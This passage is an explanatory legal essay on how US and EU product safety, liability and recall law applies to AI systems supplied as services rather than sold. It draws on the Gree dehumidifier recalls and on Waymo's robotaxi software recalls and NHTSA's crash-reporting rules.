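# Product safety law when AI is provided as a service rather than sold

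## How product safety law works and why it assumes a sale

Product safety law makes businesses responsible for dangerous goods. Legislatures and courts developed it for things that one company makes and somebody else buys, such as food, appliances, toys and cars. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are not sold this way. A robotaxi company may keep its cars and sell only rides, a chatbot may run on its developer's servers, and some AI systems never leave the company that built them. These systems can pose the same dangers as they would if they were sold, but without a sale some of the legal duties do not apply, and others apply but achieve little.

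Which rules apply depends on whether a court or regulator treats the source of the harm as a product or a service. A product is an item, or under some laws software, whose maker is responsible for its safety under product rules. A service is an activity that one party performs for another, and courts usually judge it by how much care the provider took. A defect is a shortfall in safety that triggers a legal duty to repair, warn or compensate, although each law defines it differently. A recall is the procedure by which a maker reports and remedies a safety defect, whether or not the product is returned.

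### The three jobs of product safety law

Product safety law applies at three stages of a product's life. Before a product reaches the public, it has to meet safety requirements, which may come from a regulator or a private standards body. Once the product is in use, companies that learn of a dangerous defect have to report and remedy it. After an injury, the victim can claim compensation in court.

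An essay in Lawfare, a US legal publication, divides the field more simply, into public standards that apply before harm occurs and lawsuits that follow it. This leaves out the period when a company knows of a danger but the public does not, which reporting duties and recalls exist to address.

### A dehumidifier, from first complaint to lawsuit

Gree Electric Appliances, a manufacturer in Zhuhai, China, made household dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire. Home Depot, Walmart, Sears and other US shops sold more than 2.5 million of them between 2005 and 2013, for $110 to $400 each. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for household goods, later charged Gree with reporting the defect late, misleading CPSC staff, and selling machines with a safety mark they did not qualify for. Gree agreed to a civil penalty without admitting the charges, according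 to the CPSC's *Gree Agrees to Pay Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty* (2016).

The mark belonged to UL, a private body that certifies electrical goods, and the CPSC said the machines failed UL's flammability standards. Much of the mark's influence comes from retailers. In a suit over a North Carolina house fire, an insurer noted that most US retailers will not sell electrical products without it (Insurance Journal, 2023). A company that supplies the public directly does not face that check.

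Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, every manufacturer, distributor and retailer of a product "distributed in commerce" must immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once it has information pointing to a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if no one has been injured. The CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, although a company that is truly unsure whether it must report may normally take up to 10 working days to investigate. Because the duty applies to each company separately, a retailer with many complaints about such a defect must report it even if the manufacturer does not.

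Gree reported in March 2013, according to the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter, which cited the settlement agreement. Two executives of the US companies that imported the machines knew about the fires and about tests that showed the defect, but for at least six months they disclosed nothing and kept selling the machines. In June 2025 a federal judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

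The CPSC must keep most such reports confidential, so owners usually learn of a danger later, from the recall notice. After a hearing, the statute lets the CPSC order a maker, distributor or retailer to stop distributing a hazardous product, publish a warning, and mail a notice to every person to whom the company knows the product "was delivered or sold". The CPSC can also order a repair, a replacement or a refund of the purchase price, less an allowance for use if the consumer has had the product for a year or more. All of these measures presuppose an owner who is not the maker. They require an address to write to, a person who holds the product and, for a refund, a price that somebody paid.

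Gree's first recall covered about 2.2 million dehumidifiers in the United States. The CPSC's *Gree Recalls 12 Brands of Dehumidifiers* (2013) offered owners a refund, which they could claim by telephone or through a website. The fires continued. When Gree announced the recall again in May 2014, the number of reported fires had risen from 46 to 121, according to the CPSC's *Gree Reannounces Dehumidifier Recall*, though some of these may have happened before the recall and been reported later. The CPSC's *Gree Reannounces Dehumidifier Recall Following 450 Fires* (2016) put the property damage at $19 million. In August 2023, the CPSC's *Gree Recalls 1.56 Million Dehumidifiers Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* announced another recall, of machines that shops had sold between 2011 and 2014. The CPSC then warned the public that four deaths might be connected with recalled units, which some owners were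 evidently still using.

One of the later fires broke out on September 30, 2020 in the home of Robert and Patricia Hutton in Brookfield, Wisconsin. They sued Gree in 2023. A jury awarded them $659,927 for the damage to their home and about $3.46 billion in punitive damages, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Waukesha County jury orders $3B in punitive damages* (2026). The jury calculated the punitive damages by adding one dollar for each dehumidifier sold to the company's 2020 profits. One dollar was the cost of a part that engineers had designed to prevent the fires and that Gree left out.

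The Huttons are unlikely to collect anything close to that sum, because Wisconsin caps punitive damages. The state's Supreme Court tied the cap to what a plaintiff actually recovers, according to *Wisconsin Supreme Court Affirms Brewery's Liability But Limits Asbestos Damages* (Mealey's, 2026). The Huttons' case is still a typical product claim, between a household that had a machine at home and the business that put it on the market.

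### Why a sale became the trigger

A maker loses control of a product when it sells it. Gree could change the design of its next batch, but only the owners could unplug the machines it had already sold. A recall works around this loss of control, which is why so much of the US statute concerns ways of notifying owners, such as mailing lists, websites, radio announcements and notices in languages other than English.

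The sale also sets the date for judging whether a product is defective. Open Casebook, an online textbook, explains that in US liability law a product is defective if it has the flaw "at the time of sale or distribution". When a company updates a system every few weeks and never hands it over, there is no single such date.

The CPSC oversees thousands of types of products and relies on manufacturers, importers and retailers to report safety problems. It then relies on owners to act on the warning. A recall notice must normally give the dates of manufacture and sale, the significant retailers, and the remedy available to consumers. If one company made, owned and operated a product, there would be no separate owner to notify.

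None of these rules requires a sale in the narrow sense. "Distributed in commerce" covers more than sales, and the general US liability rule, which the Congressional Research Service (2014) quotes, applies to anyone in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing products". In each case, the product passes from a business to somebody else. Motor vehicles fall under a separate US recall statute with its own wording.

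### Strict liability for products, negligence for services

Negligence is liability for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, so the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless. Strict liability is liability for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

The classic argument for strict liability is Justice Roger Traynor's concurring opinion in the California Supreme Court case *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was loading a refrigerator when a bottle of Coca-Cola broke in her hand and cut it deeply. She could not identify a specific careless act by the bottling company. The majority still let her win in negligence, because sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled carefully, and the jury could infer that the company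 had been careless in filling or checking this one.

Traynor thought this was a roundabout way of imposing liability without fault, and wanted to impose it openly. Traynor argued that a maker should be liable for a defective article "placed on the market, knowing that it is to be used without inspection". The maker can foresee some hazards and guard against their recurrence, which the public cannot do. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas a single injury may ruin the person who suffers it. An injured customer cannot rebut a company's evidence about its own factory. Retailers were already held to a warranty of safety and could then recover their losses from the wholesaler or manufacturer, so Traynor saw no point in requiring a separate claim for each sale in the chain.

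This view prevailed in the mid-1960s, when the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of US law, adopted section 402A, a rule of strict liability for sellers of defective products. Most states adopted the rule in some form, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. The Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has since replaced that section. It recognizes defects in manufacture, in design, and in instructions or warnings. Liability for design defects is closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests, because the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

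The same Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other items, such as electricity, also count when they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Services are not products, even when a business sells them, and the commentary that Bexis (2023) quotes describes courts as "unanimous" on this point.

Traynor also explained the reason for this in *Gagne v. Bertran*, which the California Supreme Court decided ten years after the bottle case. Buyers of two building lots had hired a man with a drilling rig, at $10 an hour, to test for fill, the loose earth that makes a foundation more expensive. He reported no more than 16 inches, but the builders found three to six feet. The court refused to treat the report as a guarantee. Traynor wrote that people who hire an expert can expect reasonable care and competence,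 but not infallibility: "They purchase service, not insurance." The buyers had a claim only because the driller had been careless, since an employee had noticed the deeper fill.

Another reason is that services vary. In an analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Petruta Pirvan writes that every unit of a mass-produced good should perform the same, while a service depends on the skill and judgment of whoever performs it. Pirvan argues that AI is often like a service in this respect, because its results change with the data, the setting and the people who deploy it.

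That argument is weaker than it seems for a model that one company trains and runs centrally. The model's answers differ from user to user, but a flaw in the model is common to all of them, like a flaw in a bottling line. Users cannot inspect the model, while the company can insure against the harm and spread the cost. This puts users closer to the waitress than to the buyers of the building lots. Pirvan's point is stronger where a hospital or a bank adapts a system to its own work and the way it was adapted causes the harm.

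The law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. According to the American Law Institute, a US appeals court held that a piece of software did not fit the Restatement's definition of a product. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) describes other courts that have let product claims proceed against social media platforms and a chatbot app, mostly without yet deciding whether the companies are liable. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

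### Four ways of supplying AI

Which of these rules can apply to an AI system depends on how a company supplies it. In a maker-owned fleet, the company responsible for the driving system also owns and operates the vehicles, and sells only rides. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface. An AI agent takes actions in other computer systems or in the world with little step-by-step direction, such as placing orders or changing software for a customer. Internal use means that only the developer uses the system.

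| Way of supply | Who owns the system | Who controls it in use | Who can change it | Who can be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-owned fleet | The company | The company; the rider chooses the destination | The company, across the whole fleet | Riders, other road users, pedestrians |
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider sets the limits; the user writes the requests | The provider, for all users at once | Users, and people affected by what users do with the answers |
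| AI agent acting for a customer | Usually the provider owns the model; the customer owns the accounts it works in | The customer sets the task and grants access; the agent chooses the steps | The provider changes the model; the customer changes its permissions | The customer, and outsiders whose systems, money or property the agent reaches |
| Internal use | The developer | The developer's staff | The developer | Staff, and outsiders if the system's actions reach beyond the company |

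The categories overlap in practice. Many agents run on hosted models, and a developer may use internally the same model it offers to customers. A model that people download and run on their own computers is different because they receive a copy of it.

In all four arrangements the company can normally alter or switch off the system itself, which Gree could not do. It doesn't have to wait for millions of owners to read a notice, so a dangerous service may be easier to correct than a dangerous appliance. But there may be no importer or retailer with a reporting duty of its own, and no owner who can take the system apart and find the fault, so the company may be the only one that knows about the danger.

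### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each arrangement, and answering one does not answer the others. For example, a company may owe compensation for a danger it never had to report, and a regulator may receive a report but lack the power to stop the system.

- **What triggers the duty?** It may be a sale, some other form of distribution, the first use, or an accident. EU law separates placing on the market, the first supply of a product to others in the EU in the course of business, from putting into service, the first use there, which can include use by the maker itself.
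- **Who must be told?** A notification duty may run to a regulator, to owners or to the public. It may also be absent, in which case the company can keep what it knows to itself.
- **Who can stop the use?** A power to halt sales does nothing about a system that is not for sale. The relevant power may lie with a court, with an authority that issues operating permits, or with the company alone.
- **Who pays?** Under strict liability the company pays once the injured person proves a defect and the harm it caused. Under negligence that person must also prove carelessness, often from records that only the company holds, and otherwise bears the loss or passes it to an insurer.

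## Recalling cars that the maker owns: Waymo and freeway construction zones

In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,871 automated driving systems because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo owned all the cars. The recall fell under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, now chapter 301 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces. Under the Act, a maker must report a safety defect to NHTSA, write to owners, repair the vehicles free of charge and report on the recall's progress. It may not sell the defective vehicles until it has repaired them. Only some of these duties have an effect when the maker also owns the vehicles.

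### From the first incident to the last update

This chronology comes from the July amended version of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in one event on April 11 and five more on April 19. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting about these events on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learns of freeway closures and responds to them.

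On May 18, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. On May 19 the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and addressed the causes. A separate internal body, the Safety Board, reviewed the problem on June 1 and asked for more information. On June 8 it decided on a recall.

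Waymo reported the defect on June 12, according to NHTSA's reply, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The company began installing new software on June 16, began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. It did not say whether cars still waiting for the update stayed off freeways between June 25 and June 29.

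The new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered such a zone. Waymo included little of this in the June 17 version of the report, which described the remedy in general terms and promised an update once the company had deployed a remedy.

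### What the reporting clock measures

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30118. Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a maker must notify NHTSA if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith that the defect is related to motor vehicle safety". NHTSA's rules in *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), known as Part 573, give the maker five working days from that decision. Waymo met the deadline, notifying NHTSA in four. By then 62 days had passed since the first event in Phoenix, and 25 since the events in the Bay Area.

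The clock therefore measures only how quickly a company files after deciding that a defect exists, not how long it took to decide or whether its cars kept driving into the danger in the meantime. NHTSA can decide for itself that a defect exists, but only if it knows about the incidents.

The same deadline applies to companies that sell their cars, but owners and dealers also learn of faults in those cars, and Part 573 requires the maker to summarize warranty claims and field reports in its chronology. Waymo's fleet has no outside owners or dealers. A road crew may notice one robotaxi in a closed lane, but it has no way of knowing that six others entered closed lanes that day.

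In a recall over collisions with gates and chains, far more time passed before the reporting deadline began to run. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions, the first in December 2022. Waymo had already identified the problem itself, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and later gave NHTSA information about nine more collisions. None of them injured anyone. New software had reached the whole fleet by December 26, 2024, but Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall only on May 1, 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The report is dated May 12, seven working days after that decision.

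Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, also came after the repair. Shepardson (2024) reports in *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* that the recall followed two minor collisions in quick succession in Arizona. The software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move, and in Phoenix a Waymo car had hit a pickup truck being towed backwards. NHTSA (2024) recorded that Waymo had repaired all 444 vehicles by January 12, a month before its February 13 report.

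When a carmaker recalls cars it has sold, it normally files the report first, and the repairs follow as owners bring their cars in. In these two recalls, Waymo completed the repairs before it filed the report. The recalls still told the public what had gone wrong, when, and in how many vehicles, and gave NHTSA a record to compare with the next one. Without the duty to report, Waymo could have updated the software without disclosing the problem. This duty keeps most of its value when the maker owns the cars, although the company still decides when the reporting period starts.

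### Recalled equipment that nobody bought

Waymo filed as a maker of motor vehicle equipment and recalled its driving system. Under Part 573, an equipment maker has to name every manufacturer that bought the defective part for installation in new vehicles, which lets NHTSA trace the part into other companies' products. Waymo left the fields for the purchasing manufacturer's name, address and country empty.

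NHTSA's definitions of equipment complicate Waymo's choice of category. The agency divides equipment into original equipment, which was in the vehicle when the first purchaser received it, and replacement equipment, which covers everything else. The definition of original equipment is also written for vehicles that pass through a dealer or distributor, but a driving system that Waymo installs in cars for its own use does not go through either. Waymo entered the type as "Original" in an earlier filing on flooded roads, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but left that field blank in the construction zone filing.

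The label helps determine who is responsible for a defect. The vehicle's maker is responsible for defects in original equipment, while the maker of replacement equipment is responsible for its own product. If Waymo's system is original equipment, the duty could fall on whoever counts as the maker of the finished car. Waymo has filed the reports itself, so the distinction has made no practical difference so far.

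### Letters to owners

For a sold car, most of the recall depends on a letter. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30119*, the maker must write to every registered owner it can reasonably trace, or failing that to the latest purchaser it knows of. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022), known as Part 577, gives the maker 60 days to do this after it reports to the agency. The letter has to describe the defect and the risk, explain how to get the repair, and list any precautions the owner should take until then. The rules even prescribe a label for the envelope, with white capitals on a red background. If too few vehicles come back, NHTSA can order a second letter, and after that further letters or a search for the missing owners.

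Waymo sent no letters. It saw "no need for notifications to owners, dealers or distributors" because it owned all of the affected vehicles and was applying the remedy itself. It had taken the same position in its first recall, adding in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that it had "never sold or offered for sale" any of the cars.

This reading of the rules seems sound, since Waymo would only be notifying itself. NHTSA did not object in its replies, although some of its standard wording still assumes that customers own the cars. In its acknowledgment of the recall over flooded roads, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit a draft owner letter at least five days before mailing it.

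Nothing in the Act replaces the letter with a notice that would reach riders, road workers or other drivers. Someone who leases a car for at least four months from a company with several leased vehicles must receive a copy of the notice, but a robotaxi passenger, who hires only a single ride, does not qualify. NHTSA can also require public notice, but it must first consider the size of the risk and weigh the cost against "the additional number of owners the notice may reach". For a maker-owned fleet that number is zero, so the agency would have to rely on the size of the risk alone.

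The lack of recall letters probably made little difference in this recall, because Waymo had already restricted freeway driving. Letters would matter more if a company kept defective cars on the road while it worked on a repair. Riders who hadn't been told about the defect couldn't choose to avoid the cars, as owners can when they receive a letter.

### The free remedy

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30120*, when an owner presents a defective vehicle, the maker must, without charge, repair it, replace it, or refund its price less depreciation. If the maker chooses repair but doesn't complete it adequately within 60 days, the law presumes that the repair has taken too long unless the maker can show otherwise. The maker then owes the owner a replacement or a refund.

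Much of this has no effect on Waymo because it owns the cars. It would have paid for its own software update anyway. Nobody presents a car for repair, so the 60 days never begin, and there is no separate owner to refund. Waymo therefore doesn't face the threat that pushes other makers to finish their repairs on time.

The duty to remedy the defect remains, and NHTSA can enforce it. The agency may hold a hearing on whether a maker has reasonably met the duty, on its own initiative or when an interested person applies. It can then order specific action. A road workers' union could presumably apply, but it would have to argue its case without having seen the software.

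NHTSA can also make a company speed up its repairs if delay risks serious injury or death. But it must find that more sources of spare parts or more repair shops would reasonably achieve this, and neither helps engineers finish software. On April 20, 2026, the day of the flooded-road incident, Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive, and it reported the recall before it had a final remedy. NHTSA accepted the limits as an interim measure and required an amended report describing the remedy, but it had no obvious way to make the repair arrive sooner.

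### Progress reports

A maker running a recall has to send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, over about five years. Under the 2020 text of Part 573, the quarterly reports give the number of vehicles repaired, the number that needed no repair, and the number the maker could not reach because of export, theft, scrapping or other reasons. NHTSA can use them to see when a recall has stalled and order more letters.

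The due date for the first report on Waymo's recall is unclear. In its letter of June 17, NHTSA told Waymo that the reports were required and that the first was due after the quarter "in which notification to purchasers occurs". There are no purchasers to notify, so read literally, the first report never becomes due. If Waymo files anyway, the figures will add nothing to its report of July 2, which recorded that every car had the update.

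A regulator would learn more if the maker reported whether cars with the new software still drove into construction zones. Makers don't have to report that, because Congress and NHTSA were worried about vehicles that never came in for repair. When the maker owns the fleet, installing a repair is easier than making sure it works. Whether the repair had worked was the main issue in the school bus recall, which Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes.

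### The ban on selling or introducing a defective vehicle

Once a maker has reported a defect, *§ 30112* of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from selling, offering for sale or importing a vehicle or piece of equipment that contains it. Nor may anyone "introduce or deliver for introduction in interstate commerce" such an item. Congress added this provision on defects in 2012. An ordinary carmaker therefore cannot sell its remaining stock until the defect is repaired. The ban stops applying once someone buys the item for a purpose other than resale, so a private owner may keep driving a recalled car and may even sell it.

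Waymo sells no cars, so the ban can apply to it only through the word "introduce." On a narrow reading, a company introduces a car into commerce once, when it first puts the car into service. The ban would then have stopped Waymo from adding cars with the old software to its fleet, but the 3,871 systems already in use could have kept running. On a broader reading, a company introduces its cars into commerce every day that it carries paying passengers in them, and the ban would have taken the fleet off the road, or at least off freeways.

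The narrower reading fits the text better. The text lists introduction with sale and import, which are single events, and Congress wrote a separate rule for recalled rental cars when it wanted to stop companies from using vehicles they already owned. The ban also has an exception that applies after a first purchase. If Waymo buys its cars from a carmaker for its own use, the cars have had a first purchase and may be outside the ban, but the driving system, which Waymo makes and keeps, has not had a first purchase.

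NHTSA has not settled this in its letters. In *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), it reminded Waymo that a maker may not introduce defective equipment into interstate commerce before remedying it. But Waymo had updated the whole fleet months earlier, so the reminder had no practical effect. In its two replies of May and June 2026, the agency mentioned only a different rule, the ban on selling vehicles or equipment that fail federal safety standards. That ban has little effect on a company that sells neither.

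### How far the Act covers vehicles that are never sold

Most of the Act does not require a sale. The duty to report applies to the "manufacturer of a motor vehicle or replacement equipment", whoever owns the vehicle or equipment. The ban on vehicles that fail federal safety standards covers introducing them into interstate commerce as well as selling them, as NHTSA explained in a notice about its test procedures.

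The best evidence that Congress meant to cover a company's own vehicles is an exemption it added in 2015. It lets a manufacturer put a vehicle on the road "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation" if the manufacturer agrees not to sell the vehicle afterwards. The exemption would be unnecessary if the Act did not apply to vehicles that their makers keep.

The exemption is also too narrow to cover a robotaxi service. It is open only to manufacturers that had made and distributed certified vehicles in the United States before December 4, 2015. Carrying paying passengers is hard to describe as testing alone. The exemption also lifts only the bans in section 30112, so a company that uses it still has to report defects.

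A company reluctant to report a defect has a better argument under Part 573, the NHTSA regulation that applies to vehicles and equipment that have been "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". Waymo can restrict its entire fleet remotely within a day, and a company in that position could argue that its cars have never left its direct control. NHTSA could answer that the phrase refers to leaving the factory, which a driverless car in public traffic has plainly done, and that the statute, which outranks the regulation, contains no such limit. Waymo has filed its reports without contesting the point, but a company that wanted to avoid disclosing a defect might contest it.

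### Whether NHTSA can order a fleet off the road

NHTSA can force a recall on an unwilling maker, but the procedure is slow. The agency makes an initial decision that a defect exists, sends the maker its evidence and publishes a notice. The maker and any interested person can respond before the agency makes a final decision. If it still finds a safety defect, it must order the maker to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the defect. Section 30118 gives the agency no power to order the vehicles to stop driving in the meantime.

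Congress has not provided for a federal order against driving recalled cars, whether they are privately owned or part of a robotaxi fleet. The gap is understandable for sold cars, because an order would have to bind millions of private owners. NHTSA's recall form instead has a field for non-binding consumer advisories such as "Do Not Drive". A robotaxi fleet has a single operator that could comply with an order within hours.

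Section 30163 of the same chapter allows the Attorney General to ask a federal court to stop a violation of the Act. For a fleet already in service, the government would probably have to persuade the court that continued driving counts as introduction into commerce, or that the company had breached some other duty. States that issue operating permits can act more directly, and the freeway ban of November 2026 falls under state permit law.

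Waymo itself therefore decided both to impose the May 19 restriction and to return to freeways on June 25. The recall provisions did not require the company to get NHTSA's approval for the new software before its cars went back.

### The case that ownership improves recalls

Even so, Waymo's ownership of the cars solved a problem that has troubled recalls of sold goods for decades, which is that recalled products stay in use. Every affected car had new software three weeks after the decision to recall and two weeks after the rollout began. By contrast, Gree's dehumidifiers were still in people's homes ten years after the first recall notice.

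Recalls of sold cars are also slow, so the Act provides for repeat letters and five years of progress reports. Since 2021 Congress has also required NHTSA to publish completion rates every year for recalls that have reached eight quarterly reports, which takes two years. Waymo's fleet would have reached 100% completion before the first quarterly report was due.

Owning the cars also helped Waymo before the update. It knew from each car's software records which ones had the defect, and it restricted freeway driving for all of them more than three weeks before it reported the defect. In the flooded-road case, it imposed the restriction on the day of the incident. No carmaker could have kept several thousand private drivers away from certain roads that quickly.

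These advantages depend on the company recognizing the danger and choosing to act. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving and improved how its cars handled closures, but on May 18 seven of them entered construction lanes in another region. A shared fault can appear across the whole fleet at once, and Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect. If the cars had been sold, some owners would have avoided freeways after the first reports, and some would have complained to NHTSA.

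### When a partner or a customer owns the car

The same software could also run in cars that its developer doesn't own, such as a partner company's fleet or cars sold to private customers. The table applies the federal recall rules to each arrangement.

| Duty or power | Maker-owned fleet | Partner-owned fleet | Customer-owned cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to NHTSA | Required in practice; "direct control" leaves some doubt | Required | Required |
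| Letter within 60 days | None | To the partner | To each registered owner |
| Free remedy | Nobody outside the company can claim it | The partner can claim it | Each owner can claim it |
| Progress reports | Little left to count | Cover the partner's vehicles | Show how many cars remain unrepaired |
| Ban after the report | At most, stops additions to the fleet | Stops sales of unrepaired cars to the partner | Stops sales of unrepaired new cars |
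| Who can keep a car parked | The maker | The partner, and the maker if it controls the software | Each owner |

If a partner owned the cars, the developer might still update all of them in two weeks, provided the contract let it install software without asking first. Waymo's recall was fast because Waymo controlled the software and the service, which a company can do without owning the cars. But the partner would also receive a written description of the defect, and it would have its own reasons to ask questions because it answers to passengers and insurers. It could also take its cars off the road even if the developer thought they were safe.

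Many of the old difficulties would return if the cars were privately owned. Some owners would postpone the update, and others would have moved house or sold the car. The maker could probably switch off freeway driving remotely, but owners might object to losing a feature they had paid for. On the other hand, the maker would have to send each owner a letter explaining the danger and any precautions to take, and owners could stop using the system on freeways the day they received it.

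## Did the fix work? Waymo and school buses

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. Recalls are usually measured by the share of vehicles repaired, and Waymo had already updated every affected car, so this one was already 100% complete when it began. But the cars kept passing stopped school buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had been an adequate remedy.

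### From a video in Atlanta to a recall query

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on October 17. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), put the number of vehicles at about 2,000. Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

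Waymo's engineers found a cause that month, according to the company's recall report. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. On October 30, Waymo decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet between November 5 and November 17.

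Meanwhile, the Austin school district had written to Waymo about 19 violations and asked it to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would comply, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but said its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

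The recall report, number 25E084, is dated December 10. It lists no collisions and 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14. By then, the Austin district had counted five violations in November and another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the December 1 violation came two weeks after Waymo finished installing it.

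On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced the evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. The query will assess whether the earlier recall's remedy was adequate and determine what caused the incidents that came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query concerns cars that slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The 2,895 vehicles are almost three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

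NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but did not say how many there were. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the opening document lists eight citations from Austin and marks Waymo's own count and the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

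### How NHTSA learns of defects in cars that people buy

When a carmaker sells a car, information about its faults spreads beyond the company. Owners complain to NHTSA through a public questionnaire. Dealers see the same fault in several cars and write field reports. Warranty claims show which repairs are becoming common, and a jump in sales of a spare part can suggest that the original keeps failing. Carmakers must also send NHTSA regular early warning reports.

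The opening document for PE25013 has a standard table of these sources, which lists no complaints to NHTSA, no reports from the manufacturer, no early warning reports, and one item under "other", the media report.

This is to be expected when the maker owns the fleet. An owner who drives the same car every day will notice when it starts to behave differently, but a robotaxi passenger sees only one ride, and some of the cars are empty. Software faults don't use up spare parts, and there are no warranty claims because Waymo owns the cars. Waymo has far better records than carmakers ever had of the cars they sold, including video and a log of what the software was doing, but NHTSA sees them only if a rule requires Waymo to report or if the agency asks.

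### What the Standing General Order requires

The main reporting rule is an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. It applies to companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order, 106 of them as of May 2026. It covers operators as well as manufacturers, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping its cars rather than selling them. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and sets two deadlines for driverless cars.

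| Deadline | Crashes that the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five calendar days after it receives notice | Any crash in which someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle needs a tow |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000; also those with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

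In both cases the crash must have happened on a public road, with the driving system engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. The company can't wait until it has verified what happened, because an allegation in a news story or a customer's message counts as notice. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order still relies on companies to be candid, and Cruise, another robotaxi company, once filed an incomplete crash report.

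The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. It also covers a car that contributes to a crash without touching anything, for example by forcing another driver to swerve into a parked car. **The order does not require companies to report near misses, or traffic violations that end without a crash.** None of the school bus incidents in Waymo's recall report met the threshold for reporting.

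In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. When NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, it recorded that Waymo had told it about the crash the same day and filed the required report five days later. A car that passes a school bus a second before a child steps out creates much the same danger, but because it hits no one, the company doesn't have to report the event unless it decides that the behavior is a safety defect.

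NHTSA considered widening the order in 2026 and decided against it. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives two reasons. Reporting near misses would increase the burden on companies, and the agency could also rely on sources such as consumer complaints and media reports. The second reason is weak for robotaxis, as PE25013 shows. The concern about burden is stronger, since "near miss" could cover thousands of ambiguous moments a day, but it applies less to a short list of clear violations, such as passing an extended stop arm, which a company with cameras on every car could count fairly easily.

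The order lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### Witnesses and information demands

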